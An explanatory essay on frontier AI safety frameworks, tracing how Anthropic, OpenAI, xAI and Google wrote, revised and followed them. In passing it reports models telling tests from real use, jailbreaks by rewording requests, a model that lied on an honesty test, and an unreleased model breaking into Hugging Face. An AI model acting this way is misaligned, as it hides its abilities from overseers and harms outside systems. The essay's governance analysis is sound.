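# Do written AI safety frameworks work when their effects depend on who carries them out, and where?

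## What is a safety framework, and what does it assume about its own execution?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will find and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include a biological attack carried out with a model's help, a cyberattack on essential services, and people losing control of an AI system. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, but the core is much the same. The developer decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and ties each result to a consequence such as tighter security or a delayed release.

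### Origins

The idea of a safety framework began with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became a separate organisation, METR. Anthropic credits the center with the suggestion and says it was the first major AI company to act on it. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company published its policy on 19 September 2023 and committed to pause scaling up its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

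A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out a general template with five parts: limits (which test results would mean that going further is unsafe), protections (what must be in place to contain the danger), evaluation (how to catch early warning signs), response (whether the developer is ready to pause) and accountability (how the developer ensures its commitments are "executed as intended", and how outsiders can check). METR acknowledged that the scheme would stop dangerous development only if the tests were accurate enough, and that the science of such tests was very new. It also said it expected voluntary commitments to fall short, and it revised that passage in October 2023 after readers worried that people would treat companies' policies as a substitute for regulation.

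Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set beforehand. Four more companies joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, as signatories without one. Of the remaining two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document concerned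 AI that runs on its devices.

There were still twelve frameworks when Zhu (2026) collected every public version of them for *Silent Revision*. Zhu found 43 versions, counting files that a company had replaced without changing the version number. Anthropic's policy alone has gone through nine numbered versions, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Publishing a framework is no longer purely voluntary. California requires large developers to do so, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois have followed its approach.

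### One rule, step by step

Most frameworks contain "if-then commitments". A simplified example is that if a model could significantly help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company will not release it until safeguards block that help and security keeps thieves from copying the model's files. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal form of such a rule, which uses one measure of how much risk the model poses and another of how well the safeguards work. When the risk reaches a set level, the safeguards have to reach a matching level, and the developer should be able to explain why that match leaves an acceptable amount of risk. Carrying out the rule takes seven steps, each of which depends on a condition that the text of the rule cannot ensure.

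Someone has to choose which risks a safety framework covers. A company that relies on its list assumes that it has already thought of the dangers that matter and that it correctly understands how a model's abilities would lead to harm. The lists are short and similar. METR found that the most common entries are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified.

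**Test the model.** Staff might ask it questions about laboratory work, or run trials of how far novices get with its help. This step assumes that the test draws out the model's full ability. That is hard to ensure, because a failed task can mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers prompted it badly, withheld a useful tool or stopped too soon. METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks included a commitment to draw out full ability, and nine included one on when or how often to test. Staff also need enough time with the finished model before the launch date, and the model has to behave in the test as it would elsewhere. Developers can no longer take that behaviour for granted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before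 release.

**The developer compares the result with a capability threshold**, the level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic set the threshold for weapons at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI set its own at "meaningful" assistance to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Either threshold works only if it is set at the right level and if two honest people with the same test results would agree on whether a model has crossed it. They could disagree about how much help is significant. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and words like "severe" and "acceptable" often had no measurable condition attached. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 some developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. These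 developers had to decide how to treat an unclear result, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

**Apply safeguards.** One broad group of safeguards stops users from getting dangerous help, through output filters, access limits and monitoring, and the other protects the model's files from theft. All twelve frameworks include the first group, and eleven include the second. The rule assumes that the safeguards will be ready when the model is, but Stelling and colleagues observed that companies tend to commit to "developing" safeguards rather than specify them in advance. It also assumes that the safeguards work where people use the model. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get around them by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and that no current technique holds reliably in every setting.

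**Decide on release.** A person or committee now has to look at the evidence and, if it is bad, refuse to release the model. They need to receive the evidence in full and without softening, have the authority to stop a launch, and be willing to use it when a competitor is about to ship. Nine frameworks include conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues often could not tell from the documents who had the final decision or a veto. The median company scored 0% on having a dedicated executive for risk. Some of this may have improved since, because five of the largest developers published or updated fuller frameworks ahead of legal deadlines. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's regular grading of AI companies, found that these frameworks sometimes still did not make clear who had the authority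 to decide.

After release, the company needs to notice misuse and malfunctions, identify them correctly, and be able to act. It also cannot treat the earlier test results as settled, because an unchanged model can become more dangerous when outsiders build better tools around it or find new ways to attack its safeguards.

**Revise.** All twelve companies provide for updating their frameworks, which is sensible in a field that moves this fast. The hope is that revisions reflect what the company has learned, and that outsiders can tell learning from backsliding. But Zhu found that readers could not fully identify 64% of the substantive changes to commitments from the company's own account of the revision. That figure includes changes the company mentioned vaguely; without those, the share falls to 30%. Of all the changes Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment.

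The order of the steps also matters, because an early mistake can stop later steps from working. A safeguard that depends on a test result never takes effect if the test misses the ability. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven steps has a 90% chance of going as intended, independently of the others. The chance that all seven do is then just under half (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Real frameworks are probably less fragile, because one step can make up for another. Monitoring may catch what testing missed, and developers can layer several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker has to beat them all, an approach known as defence-in-depth. This protection weakens when a single cause affects several steps at once. For example, a company short of time will rush its testing and safeguards and put too few people on monitoring.

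### Adherence, adequacy and the two gaps

A company can do everything its safety framework says and still release a dangerous model, so "compliance" is too vague a term here. Adherence is whether a company did what its framework says, and adequacy is whether doing so would keep the risk acceptably low. The Seoul signatories accepted this distinction in the last of their eight commitments, where they undertake to explain what part outsiders play in assessing "the adequacy of their safety framework" and, separately, "their adherence to that framework" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

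Judging adherence and judging adequacy require different evidence. To judge adherence, an outsider needs records of when the tests ran, who saw the results and which filters were on. To judge adequacy, the outsider needs evidence about the risks themselves, such as whether a model that passes the test can in fact help a novice build a weapon. Published scores for frameworks don't provide either kind of evidence directly. Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents commit companies to, with overall marks ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic and a median of 18%. They caution that documented commitments may not match practice, since a company could ignore commitments that earned it a high mark or take precautions it never wrote down. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) tried to record implementation. It listed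 the extent as "not clear" for two companies, and where it recorded that most measures were in operation, it relied on the companies' own answers to a survey.

Sociologists have studied this problem for longer. In a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt official rules because the rules earn them legitimacy, while the daily work goes on much as before. This creates a policy-practice gap, in which what people do differs from the written rule. For example, a café may require its toilet to be cleaned every hour, but an employee initials all twelve boxes on the cleaning rota at closing time.

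In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell drew attention to a different failure, the means-ends gap, in which people follow a rule faithfully but it does not produce its intended result. In the café, the employee really does clean every hour, but with a product that has no effect on the stomach bug going round. An inspector can catch the forged initials by comparing the rota with the employee's movements, but has to swab the surfaces to discover that the product does not work.

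The weapons rule can illustrate both gaps. If the company skips the test, or runs it after the launch, there is a policy-practice gap and adherence has failed. If the company runs the test on schedule but so poorly that the model's ability doesn't show, and the framework doesn't require a better test, the gap is between means and ends and adequacy has failed. Zhu has applied Meyer and Rowan's idea to the frameworks themselves. An organisation that cares mainly about how it looks to outsiders should be less open about unflattering changes than about flattering ones. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, against 52% of those that strengthened one. This fits the theory, but it concerns what companies announce and is at best indirect evidence about what their staff do.

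### Two kinds of context

Many of the conditions in the seven steps concern the organisational context, meaning the staff, resources, authority, incentives and habits of the body that carries out the framework. They include whether there are enough testers, whether the safety team sees the results in time, and whether anyone can delay a launch without ruining their career. Other conditions concern the deployment context, which is the setting in which a model runs, including its users, tools, permissions, active safeguards and the organisation around it. The same model might answer questions in a chat window behind its developer's filters, or work overnight inside a bank's computer systems with a set of passwords and nobody reading the logs. Testing the model in the chat window gives rather little evidence about how it would behave in the bank's systems.

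The Seoul commitments cover both who carries out a framework and where. Companies are to consider the context in which they develop and deploy their models when they assess risk, and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work. Companies decide for themselves how much is sufficient.

### What outsiders have been able to establish

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest review of the evidence so far. More than 100 experts helped to prepare it, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio and colleagues describe the frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use, and call their effectiveness "uncertain". This is partly because the frameworks concentrate on a few kinds of risk and typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation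 or nuclear power. It is also because their practical effect depends on how well, and how fully, companies implement them. Bengio and colleagues had no closer evidence of a track record to cite than a study of AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had kept them unevenly.

They give three reasons why outsiders had done so little to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Most of the frameworks were recent, companies had published little information, and no standardised external audit existed. Incidents were also rarely reported, and without such reports nobody can tell how consistently companies apply their safeguards or how much risk the safeguards remove. Bengio and colleagues also list as open questions which commitments companies are meeting and what keeps them from meeting the rest.

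Outside access has widened a little since that review appeared in February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the four companies. The assessment is more relevant to how much danger remains than to whether each company had followed its framework.

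## How tightly do the frameworks bind the companies that wrote them?

Checking whether a company follows its framework makes sense only if the framework rules something out. If a framework lets the chief executive proceed whatever the tests show, the company can release a dangerous model without violating it. How much a framework rules out depends on its wording, who can override it, and how easily the company can rewrite it.

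### Who decides at OpenAI

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025. It uses affordance analysis, a method from research on how objects shape what people do with them. For example, a car with a seat-belt warning light requests that the driver buckle up, while a car that won't start until the belt clicks demands it. The method grades these effects from "allow", the weakest, through "encourage" and "request" to "demand", and uses "discourage" and "refuse" for actions that a design hinders or blocks. Users can work around all of these except a demand or a refusal. The method also considers whether people notice what they could do, have the skill to do it, and have the backing of the institutions around them.

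Coggins and colleagues first checked which dangers OpenAI had committed to testing for. They used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. OpenAI had prioritized biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. They found requests for some testing in three of the 24 categories and for some research in another three. In the other 18, which range from fraud to environmental harm, the framework only allowed testing. Coverage was partial even for weapons, since OpenAI planned research rather than regular tests on nuclear and radiological weapons and left out autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives.

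That count measures how many risks a framework covers, not how firmly it binds the company. A company could bind itself firmly on three risks or loosely on all 24. OpenAI wrote its framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it deals with biased or inaccurate answers elsewhere. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for several such problems.

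OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair and is responsible for resourcing the work. Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. It can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group is supposed to aim for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing severe risks.

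The board is the main check on the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse them. Coggins and colleagues classed these powers as requests, and doubted the committee's independence because Sam Altman, the chief executive, had co-led it when OpenAI set it up in May 2024. That objection was out of date, since Altman left the committee that September. Their other example is stronger. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week, which suggests that its power to overrule a chief executive may have little effect in practice.

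Coggins and colleagues also concluded that the framework encouraged OpenAI to release models with "Medium" dangerous abilities. They based this on OpenAI's decision to drop the "low" and "medium" labels, which the company said played no part in its operations. The conclusion is a stretch, because OpenAI had already released its o1 model with Medium ratings in 2024, and removing a label that triggered nothing seems closer to allowing such releases than to encouraging them.

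### Could any company's own document demand anything?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) contains what look like requirements. Models that reach the "High" threshold "are required to have" effective safeguards before release. At the "Critical" threshold, the instruction in all three risk areas is to "halt further development" until the company has specified good enough safeguards. Yet Coggins and colleagues concluded overall that the framework required nothing and so guaranteed no safety practice. They did not include either passage among the clauses they set out and rated.

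Coggins and colleagues based their verdict on a more general argument, that leadership can bypass the process and that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that reasoning, no document a company writes for itself could ever demand anything, however strict its wording. A statute is also only text, but it binds people because courts and officials are ready to enforce it. The method can account for such enforcement through its conditions, which include institutional legitimacy, but Coggins and colleagues say they did not systematically analyse the regulatory environment.

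The top of the scale therefore doesn't distinguish a strict self-written framework from a lax one. A better comparison is how hard each framework makes it for the company's leaders to do what they want. One chief executive might need the board's approval to overrule the safety advisers, while another could overrule them alone and also choose who they are. OpenAI's framework is near the lax end by this measure.

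Giving the chief executive the final word is consistent with international standards for managing risk. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with these standards and noted that the main ones place ultimate responsibility with top management. The standards also call for enough resources and for separating the people who manage risk from the people who oversee them. Most of the frameworks were ambiguous about resources or did not address them. However, Ziosi and colleagues found the standards too abstract to copy directly, and bodies such as ISO revise them only about every five years.

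The standard that safeguards have to meet is a separate problem. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the 2025 revision brought "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A commentary posted online, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the structure more sensible than before but objected that the sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". Both descriptions can be true, because a company can explain in more detail what it will check without specifying how sure it has to be.

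### What happened when a model reached the top threshold

The instruction to halt became relevant in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical means, roughly, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet a set of stricter security controls.

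That could count as halting development, depending on how one reads the clause, which applies only "until" OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so the framework's firmest requirement lapses once the company has specified what it considers sufficient. The clause does not require an outsider to agree. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for its release.

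The thresholds may still have had some effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It is unclear how much of this was due to the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern, one of which was that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company might well have slowed down after such an incident even without a framework.

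OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the document. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company's models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023, and The Next Web reported that outside organisations would take part in the revision. OpenAI was therefore reconsidering its strictest rule in the same weeks it had to apply it, though it is reasonable to improve a rule after using it for the first time.

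In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Manipulation was not among the three priorities of April 2025, so legal requirements seem to have widened the list. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's approach, including the practices that go beyond what the law requires, which are the ones OpenAI is freest to change.

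### Scores for twelve companies

OpenAI's loose wording is fairly typical. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, they made 780 separate judgements, one for each company on each of their 65 criteria. For every judgement they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Beside the median of 18%, they calculated a "peer ceiling", the mark that an imaginary company would get if it copied the best-scoring commitment on every criterion from whichever company had made it. That came to 54%. Both figures varied by area:

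| Area | Median company | Peer ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 points |

The differences between the areas are more informative than the overall mark. Companies often explain gaps in their frameworks by saying that the science is young. This is a fair defence in risk analysis, where even combining the best ideas of all twelve companies would earn only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. It is a weaker defence in governance, because other industries have long had internal auditors and risk officers with real authority, and a company can set up an audit department without any scientific advance. Yet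 seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a risk officer's role in detail.

Most of the companies also qualified major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several measured their own risk relative to their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks make more sense as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account.

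A score of 18% measures how close a company's framework comes to an ideal that the researchers set, not how safe the company is or how many of its promises it will keep. Siméon Campos, the lead author of the scheme behind the criteria, also co-wrote the scoring study, and people with a different ideal would probably have given different marks. Stelling and colleagues note that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that their scoring involved subjective judgement. A company could also collect marks for many mild promises without making one that would stop a launch.

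A score also doesn't show how long a commitment will last. Anthropic had the highest score in December 2025 and replaced most of its policy less than three months later.

### Escape clauses

Discretion is the room a rule leaves for the person applying it to decide what it requires. Phrases like "as appropriate" create some discretion, and a company that writes its own rules has more because it can change them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best example, since it is the oldest framework and the company has kept a public record of its revisions. Under the latest of its nine versions, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive proposes changes with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic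 set up to help keep the company accountable, but the trust cannot veto them.

Anthropic's framework let the company loosen its own restrictions in some circumstances from the start, as Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version allowed this in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, made this much easier. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

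OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, which Coggins and colleagues quote in an endnote. OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a model with High or Critical abilities. It must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to back that up. These conditions are more demanding than Coggins and colleagues suggest in their summary, which says the chief executive may deploy more dangerous models "especially if other AI developers do so", but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

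Clauses like these make every commitment depend on what competitors do. Williams and Freund observe that many people nonetheless took Anthropic's promise to pause as binding, and that the company failed to correct them.

### The promise to define the next level

Early versions of Anthropic's framework relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), graded sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know what the next danger looked like before it got close.

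In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of breaking a 2023 promise about ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the company had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy included ability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was approaching ASL-4, and that the current policy contained no evaluations described in that detail.

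Anthropic's own records show that it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, and that it disclosed this about seven weeks before the release. In the policy's changelog, the company wrote that in March 2025 it "decided not to maintain" the commitment because the thresholds did not fall naturally into discrete levels and the rule added needless complexity. The disclosure was easy to miss, though, because Anthropic's page of policy updates does not mention the dropped promise. There, Anthropic (2026) describes the same revision as adopting a general commitment to reconsider thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Obsolete corrected its article to note that a marked-up copy linked from that page did discuss the change.

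Anthropic made another revision about a week before the release. Its ASL-3 security standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it had to protect against. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the model's filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to it. The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic was fitting the standard to the security it had ready. Its argument does at least address the weapons risk, and the published record can't show whether that reasoning or the state of its security came first.

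Companies revise some rules because they had trouble keeping them. After completing a round of tests three days late in 2024, Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying that the shorter one led to rushed, poorer work. That may well be right, but companies will often give the same explanation whether they relax a rule because they learned something or because it was inconvenient.

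### Version 3.0 and the end of the implied pause

When Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, it removed language that had described earlier versions as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that this commitment implied a pause whenever the safeguards were not ready.

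Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. The plan and the recommendation differ more for a model that could automate the work of leading research teams. The industry recommendation includes security roughly strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic's own plans include funding ambitious security research, keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, and publishing what it finds. It hopes the industry will adopt the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

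Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy started from strong future safeguards, which the company could weaken if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix sets out when that would happen. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If a single competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development to do so. The company concedes that it will often lack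 the information to tell which situation it is in. Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most.

Anthropic added two documents to make up for some of this. A risk report, due every three to six months, covers the company's public models and some that it uses only internally. The report must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that are "not hard commitments", and the company will publicly grade itself against them. Outside review of the risk reports is required only in limited circumstances.

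### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument depends on a pause having little influence on anyone else. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but they think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have moved others to act. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation.

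The second reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could oblige the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or to stop. This incentive can matter even if nobody falsifies test results. When the evidence is ambiguous, staff can ask for one more test or read the definition strictly, and each decision looks defensible.

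Two weeks before rewriting its policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold "is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than an earlier one. Version 3.0 of the policy then removed the threshold, leaving only a much higher one. The decision about Opus 4.6 was close enough for an incentive to matter, but none of this shows that the incentive influenced it.

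There is also evidence on the other side. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them, and OpenAI declared Astra Critical despite a clause about halting development. In both cases, however, the company had or was preparing safeguards that it considered good enough for release. Neither case shows what a company would do if it had no such safeguards and declaring a threshold would mean shelving the model, which is when the incentive not to declare it would be strongest.

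Williams and Freund started out rather negative about version 3.0 and became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, falling behind its competitors. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency, which they preferred. They also thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, so they saw less of a loss than many critics did.

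This is a persuasive argument for dropping an empty promise, but a weaker one for the particular replacement, because Anthropic could have made smaller promises that it was able to keep. Williams and Freund suggest some, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They think a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release would provoke a much weaker reaction than a broken promise to pause.

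### Four more revisions in five months

Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, tightening some parts and loosening others. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The latest text says it "would strongly consider" doing so even where no commitment applies. This is an "allow" on the scale that Coggins and colleagues used. Version 3.2 tightened the policy a little by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in July, requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public risk report, but it reduces the minimum number of employees who must receive the complete report from all staff with regular clearance to about 200.

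Definitions have also changed. In February, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May revision seems to require more ability, since a model must be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but it lowers the required harm to damage comparable to that of COVID-19.

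Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research twice since February. It now treats the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, or is about to, for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July Anthropic specified that the second test is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools are making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress may stay steady. The same threshold defines the "highly capable" models covered by two of Anthropic's promises. One is to delay development, and the other is to bring in an outside reviewer if its report is heavily redacted. Anthropic can therefore loosen both promises by changing the threshold, without rewording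 either.

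## Have AI developers followed their own frameworks?

A company can rewrite its framework, but outsiders can compare what it does with the version in force at the time. Most of the evidence comes from companies that chose to report their own lapses or from critics who were looking for violations. It includes some clear failures, several disputes over wording, and a few cases in which a framework seems to have changed what a company did.

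### Anthropic's review of its first year

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four ways it had not followed the text exactly. The best known, a round of tests that finished three days late, was probably the least important. The company had also left some basic techniques out of its tests, such as letting a model reason step by step before answering, or giving it several attempts and counting the best one. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models as a result, and said it had begun to track such omissions.

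The remaining two shortfalls had different causes. Anthropic replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work on its own with tasks it considered better. On one reading of the policy, it should have amended the policy as well. The policy also mentioned a safety margin, meant to make the tests give a warning before larger models became dangerous. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that margin. Anthropic said it could not confidently predict one with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

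In the first year under its policy, Anthropic fell short four times, through an oversight, an ambiguity, a lack of technical capacity and, in the late tests, something close to a choice, since it said the extra days had let its staff do better work. It judged that none of the four had created more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track compliance. A more flexible policy would prevent violations by requiring less of staff, while better tracking would change what they do. In early 2026, Anthropic also widened the channels for reporting suspected violations and gave employees an informal way to raise questions.

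### Disputes over wording

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for hacking ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties that rating to safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that it had tried to clarify this in the safety report released with the model.

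Critics disputed both the reading of the framework that this defence relies on and its claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI had based its conclusion about autonomy on indirect tests and expert judgement, and it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI has elsewhere described treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, but it did not do so for autonomy here. Even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI had noticed the problem by the time it released the model and could have amended the framework first.

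A numerical threshold did not prevent a similar dispute at xAI, the company behind the Grok models. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes this and other cases that the Midas Project collected. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. The score was not in doubt, so the dispute arose from xAI's decision to exempt the model, not from poor measurement. Gallagher notes that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

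The case against Google is weaker. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that those for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that the company had run additional ones. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model. Google's answers are hard to reconcile, but the passage that Gallagher quotes commits Google to carrying out evaluations, which it says it did, and doesn't mention publishing them.

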